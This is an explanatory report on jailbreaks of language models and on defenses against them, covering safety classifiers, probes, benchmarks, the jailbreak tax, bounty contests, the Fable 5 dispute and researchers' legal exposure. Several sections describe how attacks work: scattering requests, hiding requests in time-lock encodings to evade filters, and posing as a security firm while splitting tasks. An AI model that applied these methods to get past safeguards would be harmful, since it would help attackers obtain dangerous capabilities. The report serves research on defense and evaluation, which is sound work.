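Adversarial training generates attacks during training and teaches the model to refuse them. R2D2, released with HarmBench in 2024, does this with GCG suffixes, which it keeps updating as the model changes. Latent adversarial training looks for changes to the model's internal activations, instead of the prompt, that cause harmful behavior, and trains the model to behave well despite them. This could protect against many different prompts if they produce similar internal states.

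Circuit breakers, also introduced in 2024, train the model to divert the activations that accompany harmful content, so a harmful answer breaks down even after it has begun. In principle, this addresses the shallowness that Qi and colleagues found in ordinary safety training.

None of these methods has held up against attackers who adapt. R2D2 resisted GCG well, but Andriushchenko and colleagues succeeded against it on every request they tried. They combined a prompt containing examples of compliance with a random search for a suffix. Li and colleagues' human red teams defeated latent adversarial training and circuit breakers in multi-turn conversations. Nasr and colleagues later reached a 100% attack success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench.

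Training on a fixed set of attacks failed to generalize for language models, as it had for image classifiers. In the image research, only methods that optimized new attacks throughout training gave meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack they optimized. R2D2, a defense for language models, fits this description. For images, researchers can mathematically define the set of attacks to defend against, for example as all small changes to the pixels, but nobody has a comparable definition of all the ways to ask a question.

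### Protecting open-weight models

Someone who has downloaded a model can disable its classifiers and remove its refusals, and the developer can't patch the copy. To make the refusals harder to remove, developers can use tamper-resistant training, which simulates fine-tuning attacks and looks for weights that stay safe after them. But an attacker can use data or settings the developer didn't simulate, or train for longer.

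Data filtering removes dangerous material before training so that the model never learns it. An attacker who gets past the model's refusals then still can't extract that knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes early evidence that filtering can prevent harmful abilities while preserving harmless ones, but says it is unclear how precise and effective the method is in practice. An attacker may also be able to restore the missing material by fine-tuning the model on it or including it in the prompt. Filtering seems better suited to narrow subjects than to general skills such as programming, which have many harmless uses.

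### Safety classifiers

Classifiers are separate from the main model, so developers can update them without retraining it. Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, is a language model fine-tuned to label conversations safe or unsafe based on a list of forbidden categories.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that nearly every jailbreak technique they tested could be detected by at least one filter. Success rates measured on an unfiltered model may therefore overstate the danger to a product with filters. But those jailbreaks targeted the model's safety training, and an attacker who knows about a filter can target the filter too. A developer who ran all the filters to get their combined coverage would also have to deal with the false alarms from each one.

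Nasr and colleagues targeted filters that detect prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters and 71% of the time against the fourth. The researchers could see each filter's confidence score, which gave them more feedback than most products would.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defenses, including prompt changes and classifiers, against 19 attacks. No single defense was best in every case, but well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection with little loss of quality. The attacks were single-turn methods from earlier work, so the result applies to attackers who use known techniques. Nasr and colleagues, however, found that stacking detectors did not stop adaptive attacks.

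#### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

The most thoroughly tested classifiers are Anthropic's. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and block. The rules allow explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote examples of allowed and blocked conversations. The researchers varied these by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques, then trained two classifiers on the results.

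The first classifier checks the prompt and blocks attempts to have the model encode its answer. The second checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token, it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it can stop the answer partway.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype defense, and about 183 of them were active. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, but nobody got answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The more successful attackers often reworded questions to sound harmless or got the model to produce very long answers that happened to satisfy the automated grader.

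However, this prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, focused on chemical weapons. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, used 23.7% more compute, and reduced the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. The 3,000 hours of red teaming tested the earlier prototype, not this version.

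Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes another test, a public demonstration in February 2025 in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The contest was easier than a real attack because a grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

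#### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless material for the model to reassemble, or have the model write its answer in substitute terms that looked innocent on their own. The paper's *exchange classifier* judges the answer together with the prompt, which makes the hidden meaning easier to see.

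Running this classifier on everything took 50% more compute than the older pair, so the researchers added a lighter first stage that passes suspicious exchanges to a second, more compute-intensive one. The first stage can raise many false alarms because it only passes exchanges on rather than blocking them. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

The final version replaces the first stage with a linear probe, which reuses activations the main model has already computed. At token t, the probe calculates a score

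zₜ = w·aₜ + b,

where aₜ contains activations from all the model's layers and w and b are learned. Its cost is close to zero. Averaging scores over 16 tokens during training keeps one odd word from triggering a block.

Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole conversation, while the probe has to judge it at every token. A harmful conversation may begin with a harmless greeting, and standard training would push the probe to treat the greeting as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted the error at each token by

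wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ),

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score and τ controls how concentrated the weights are. Tokens that the probe considers harmless get little weight, so it can call the greeting harmless without much penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets a heavy one.

When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines the probe's score with that of a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they do better than either alone. The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

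| System | Compute relative to the older pair | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. The savings in computing are large and clear, but the security ranking is less certain. Counts of two, five and one are too small to separate the three newer systems, and the questions and payments changed between tests.

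No participant in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without the probe that gave answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. According to a footnote, however, experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty program's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* also reports that government red teams found vulnerabilities in several versions of the classifiers, both before and after deployment.

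### How long it takes to break a safeguard

Since attackers keep succeeding, the UK AI Security Institute also measures how long its experts need to break a model's safeguards. It compared two models released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. The experts broke the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack. The second model took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. The institute had still found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by then.

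The improvement is uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's red team, described a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse but only 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Recent models from different developers took between about 30 minutes and five hours to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also found large differences between developers.

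More capable models still have these gaps. In data from a public red-teaming competition, models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies attributed gains in robustness mainly to deliberate investment in defenses such as classifiers.

The number of hours experts need to break a defense is a rough measure of its strength, since it depends on who is attacking and what they already know. It may also fall as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

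### Could any defense be complete?

Three theoretical arguments suggest that a perfect defense is impossible. Each depends on assumptions that fit some real systems better than others.

#### Long prompts can bring back bad behavior

In 2023, Wolf and colleagues argued that if safety training makes a behavior rare but not impossible, some prompt can bring it back. A simplified version treats the model as a mixture

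P = αB + (1−α)G,

where G behaves well, B behaves badly and α is the small weight on B. A prompt s changes the odds of B to

(α/(1−α)) × B(s)/G(s).

If each sentence of the prompt is e^β times as likely under B as under G, then n sentences multiply the odds of B over G by e^(βn). The two components become equally likely after about ln(1/α)/β sentences. If α is one in a million and β = 1, that takes about 14 sentences. Making α a thousand times smaller adds only about seven.

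The assumption that α is above zero is reasonable, because language models assign some probability to almost any text. It is less clear that a real model behaves like such a mixture, or that an attacker can always find sentences that favor B. Many-shot jailbreaking, in which more examples of compliance steadily weaken refusals, suggests that something similar happens in real models. But the argument applies only to the model itself. A classifier can still block the long prompt or the answer, and a limit on prompt length can stop the attacker before the odds shift toward B.

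#### Filters cannot recognize every harmful meaning

In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues argued that filters cannot reliably censor text based on its meaning. If a model can follow instructions to encrypt its answer, a filter without the key can't decrypt it. An attacker can also split a forbidden task into permissible questions and combine the answers.

The encryption argument assumes that the filter must let through text it can't decode. Anthropic's classifiers instead learn to block attempts to set up a code, though they also refuse some harmless ones. Codes can also make the model less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a graduate-level science test fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and 49% with the other. This difference suggests that a better attack might preserve more of the model's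 ability.

Attacks that split a harmful task into separate questions are harder to prevent, because no single exchange has to contain anything forbidden. Developers can look for patterns across conversations, but an attacker can spread the questions over several accounts or models. The attacker must know enough to choose the right questions and combine the answers, so this method helps experts more than novices.

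#### A weak filter can miss what a strong model understands

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a more precise result using time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. The attacker picks two large primes, p and q, multiplies them to get n, and encrypts a harmful request with a key derived from

r^(2^t) mod n,

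where r is random. Knowing p and q gives the attacker a shortcut. Anyone else, as far as cryptographers know, must square r about t times in sequence.

The encrypted request looks like random bits. The attacker uses these bits in place of the random choices a language model makes when it writes text, to produce an innocent-looking prompt. The target model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle to decrypt the request, and answers it. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

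The assumption about speed is realistic, because developers want filters to use less compute than the models they guard. The ciphers that Wei and colleagues warned about are a practical example of the problem. A filter as capable as the model would avoid this problem, but Ball and colleagues ask how developers would align such a filter, and why they would then need the original model.

The proof also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals. The probe in Anthropic's 2026 system has that access, so the theorem does not cover it, though the probe might still miss a hidden request.

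The proof's least realistic assumption is that the model has this weakness. The proof shows that such a model can exist, and the researchers built one that searches its prompts for hidden puzzles. They acknowledge that it is contrived, but note that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum smart contract.

Even if a prompt gets through, an output filter could still catch the answer. Ball and colleagues proved a second result for these filters, which holds even when the filter runs longer than the model. It applies when harm is hard to recognize from the text, as in a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. Instructions for making a weapon fit this condition less well, because the attacker has to be able to read them.

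#### Imperfect defenses can still be costly to break

These arguments concern whether a perfect defense can exist, not whether a defense can make attacks impractical. Most encryption could also be broken with unlimited computing power, but it remains useful because nobody has enough to break it. Nasr and colleagues note that a defense is not secure in this sense if a cluster of graphics processors can break it within 24 hours. No jailbreak defense is close to being as secure as encryption, but jailbreak defenses may still stop attackers with little skill or patience.

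Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a project that requires many steps. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But with a universal jailbreak the steps are not independent, because an attack that works on one will probably work on the others. Attackers can also retry the steps that fail.

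An expert who spends seven hours finding a jailbreak can share it with people who could never have found it. Developers of closed models can respond by watching for repeated violations, banning accounts and updating their classifiers. The effort required of attackers then depends on how quickly a new jailbreak spreads and how quickly the developer fixes it.

The UK AI Security Institute expects even strong safeguards to give only temporary protection, because the cost of building a model with any given ability tends to fall until developers with weaker safeguards can afford it. The institute calls the time before this happens an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and others can prepare for the ability to become widely available.

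## How is a jailbreak measured, and how much does it matter?

Two teams can report very different attack success rates for the same attack on the same model. The rate depends on which requests they choose, how many tries they allow and what their judge counts as a success.

### Benchmarks and judges

In 2024, three groups of researchers tried to make the figures comparable. HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, set a standard list of 510 harmful behaviors, a fixed response length and a trained classifier to judge the responses. JailbreakBench, by Chao and colleagues, pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on similar subjects, so testers can also measure over-refusal. It also publishes the attack prompts that researchers submit, which lets others repeat the results.

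StrongREJECT, by Souly and colleagues, supplies its own requests but is best known for its scoring. Many earlier judges counted any answer that wasn't a refusal. A StrongREJECT judge also rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. If r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c are the two ratings, the score is

(1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8.

It runs from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1.

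Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, showed how much the measured ASR depends on the judge. They ran eight attacks on three open-weight models, using the same 50 requests, and scored the responses with three judges. The first, keyword matching, counts a response as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third is the model Qwen3-30B, following StrongREJECT's criteria. The table gives the average ASR across the three models for five of the attacks.

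| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The rare-language attack translated each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu or Guarani and the reply back into English. It ranked first of the eight attacks by keyword matching and last by StrongREJECT's criteria. The researchers read 50 replies from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 merely translated the request. Such replies contain no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts them as jailbreaks.

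The number of tries can also change how attacks rank. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat the nested-fiction attack by 32 percentage points. The rewriting attack trailed by 50 points after the researchers limited both to five responses per request, which also meant cutting it from five parallel searches to one. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for the individual responses, so they could show that the judges disagree but not how often each is wrong.

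A fixed collection of attacks can also make a weak model look strong. Ubicloud, a cloud company, gave the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 93.5 out of 100 for resisting the PAIR and GCG attacks in JailbreakBench. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), from the AI-testing nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that the same model refused every harmful request made directly, but that three simple attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain. One was a prompt posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model. It took about 15 minutes to set up and worked unchanged.

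MLCommons, an industry consortium, has a jailbreak benchmark that reports the difference between a model's safety scores with and without attacks. That difference is informative only if the attacks are good.

### The jailbreak tax

An attack can get a detailed answer that is wrong. Researchers call the loss of answer quality under attack the "jailbreak tax". If a model's accuracy is A₀ normally and A₁ under the jailbreak, the tax is

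(A₀ − A₁)/A₀.

Measuring how much a jailbreak degrades a model's answers requires questions with known answers, so researchers usually use exam questions instead of requests about weapons. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models to refuse questions in subjects such as mathematics, then jailbroke them and graded the answers. The models lost up to 91% of their accuracy under some attacks but little under others, including many-shot jailbreaking. An attack's success rate did not predict how much accuracy the model lost.

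The two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues tried on Claude Opus 4 also differed in their jailbreak tax, which was 56% for the first and 34% for the second. Under the first attack, the model scored 32% on a graduate-level science test with four choices per question, where guessing would score about 25%. An attacker using that attack would get little help from the model on questions this hard.

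More capable models seem to lose less of their performance when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. The average loss, or jailbreak tax, was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such pattern across Llama models of 8 to 405 billion parameters. The choice of attacks may explain part of the difference. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, and the larger Claude models could decode some that Haiku could not. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

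The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, had almost no jailbreak tax. Opus 4.6 lost 2% of its accuracy. The attack searches for text that gets a question past the classifiers when placed before it. The question stays the same, so the model can ignore the added text and answer normally. On 25 harmful biology prompts, 92% to 100% of the exchanges got past Anthropic's classifiers, depending on the model.

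Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, therefore advise developers not to rely on the tax for safety. But their main tests used multiple-choice questions, and the average loss was 40% in a preliminary test on a longer task with tools. Jailbreaks may still interfere with the extended work a serious project requires.

### Contests

Contests measure what a crowd of motivated people can do. In HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition described by Schulhoff and colleagues, more than 2,800 people submitted over 600,000 prompts. Most levels required them to make a model output an exact phrase despite the developer's instructions. A computer could check for the phrase, so there was no judge to make mistakes. But the contest measured whether people could control the model, which is closer to prompt injection, not whether they could obtain harmful information.

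Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests and reuses the attacks to test new models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, it was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both tested in November 2026. These low figures are for a single attempt, and an attacker can make many. Attacks collected in earlier contests may also miss the weak points of a new model.

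### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker would have to spend. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke published jailbreaks into 67 components, such as personas, encodings and follow-up messages, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer designed 500 more.

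The tests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The researchers first tried each attack on eight requests in a domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it succeeded on half of those, they tried it on the full set of 72. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set. The price is the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search.

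| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The last two figures are statistical lower bounds. The automated judge rarely reported a false success but missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers identified, so the counts are probably too low. The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a real attacker would pay.

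The larger limitation is that Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target, which are the most likely to defeat a well-protected model, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but the UK AI Security Institute had found one within six hours in April, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the results as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The results are strong evidence that some developers had not blocked cheap attacks, but much weaker evidence that the others were secure.

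### The Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026, a major model was taken offline because of a disagreement about how serious one jailbreak was. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 has extra safeguards to block dangerous uses, but within days researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on June 11 (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*).

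On June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without government approval. The order applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Officials argued that the jailbreak gave access to dangerous hacking abilities. One told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they did not exceed the level set by Mythos (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access. At least five other companies had also called officials. Fortune (2026) cites reports that the administration was also worried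 about unauthorized Chinese access, so the jailbreak may not have been the only motive.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask.

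Anthropic's later tests support its claim that the jailbreak added little. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit one of them, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. But Anthropic ran these tests itself. It also lists exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable 5's classifiers should block, so the safeguards did fail, even if the harm was small.

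The government's legal case was also open to question. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms on ordinary programming work. The company also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and prompt warning of significant jailbreaks. Users regained access to Fable 5 on July 1.

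### Grading severity

The dispute exposed the lack of any agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic then published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, on which it had worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores on four axes:

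- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other qualities. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise, for instance if no fix is available soon, but not lower.

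Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. A jailbroken model that found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have given an attacker a large capability gain. Finding the same flaw with a jailbroken model today would give an attacker no gain, because every security scanner already detects it.

This rule favors the position Anthropic took in the dispute, since a technique that only matches what weaker models can do would score at or near zero. The rule is reasonable as a measure of added danger, but when one developer releases a capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of other developers' models get lower severity scores even though the public is no safer.

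CNAS proposes different axes, including whether a jailbreak works for only a single reply or throughout a long task with tools. It also wants government agencies to reproduce reported jailbreaks and test them on other companies' models, so that the assessment would not depend on the developer. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system, modeled on the one security teams use for software flaws (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

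### Evidence of real misuse

People have used AI models to prepare serious crimes, but many of them may not have needed a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues cite the bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025, which the perpetrator planned with help from ChatGPT. OpenAI said at the time that the answers contained information already available online. Timm and colleagues also cite research on the terrorist group Boko Haram, which has used leading models for help with combat and daily operations. These cases show that people seek harmful help from models, but not how much safeguards reduced the help they received.

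A cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is clearer evidence about jailbreaks. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and got into a few of them. The attackers told the model it was working for a legitimate security firm and split the operation into tasks that each looked harmless. Claude did most of the work, though it sometimes made up results, such as login details that didn't work. The jailbreak was simple, but it let a small team run an operation that would otherwise have needed many more skilled people.

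How much one more jailbreak matters depends on what else the attacker could use. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that a Claude model less powerful than Fable 5 had helped him produce working ransomware in a demonstration. He concluded that governments should concentrate on making computer systems harder to attack. FAR.AI's researchers conclude instead that every capable model needs adequate safeguards, because if one model refuses, an attacker can try another. Both arguments imply that jailbreaking the best-protected model is most dangerous when that model can do something no poorly protected one can. Attackers already have alternatives for most ordinary fraud or simple malware, but a few months of effective protection could matter a great deal for advanced hacking or biological weapons.

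### The legal position of researchers

People who look for jailbreaks to report them take some legal risk. Most developers' terms of service forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, so a company can close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorized access to computers, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. Courts have not settled whether jailbreaking a chatbot violates either law. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that policy does not stop companies from suing, and it may not cover research on harmful outputs that involves no conventional security flaw.

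Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that developers promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith research that follows rules for protecting users and disclosing problems. Independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies, to keep companies from favoring friendly researchers.

Progress since then has been partial. In October 2024, US copyright officials declined to exempt this kind of AI research from Section 1201. They found that the obstacles researchers described, such as account bans, came mostly from sources other than that law, so an exemption would not remove them. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, and co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both pay for certain findings about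 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, finds that companies dispute the severity of its reports, set their own timetables and do not guarantee a fix.

After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic opened a program for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. CNAS recommends that the US government set up a permanent process for receiving and checking such reports. This would let researchers take a finding to the government when a developer disputes it, but the developer could still close the researchers' accounts.
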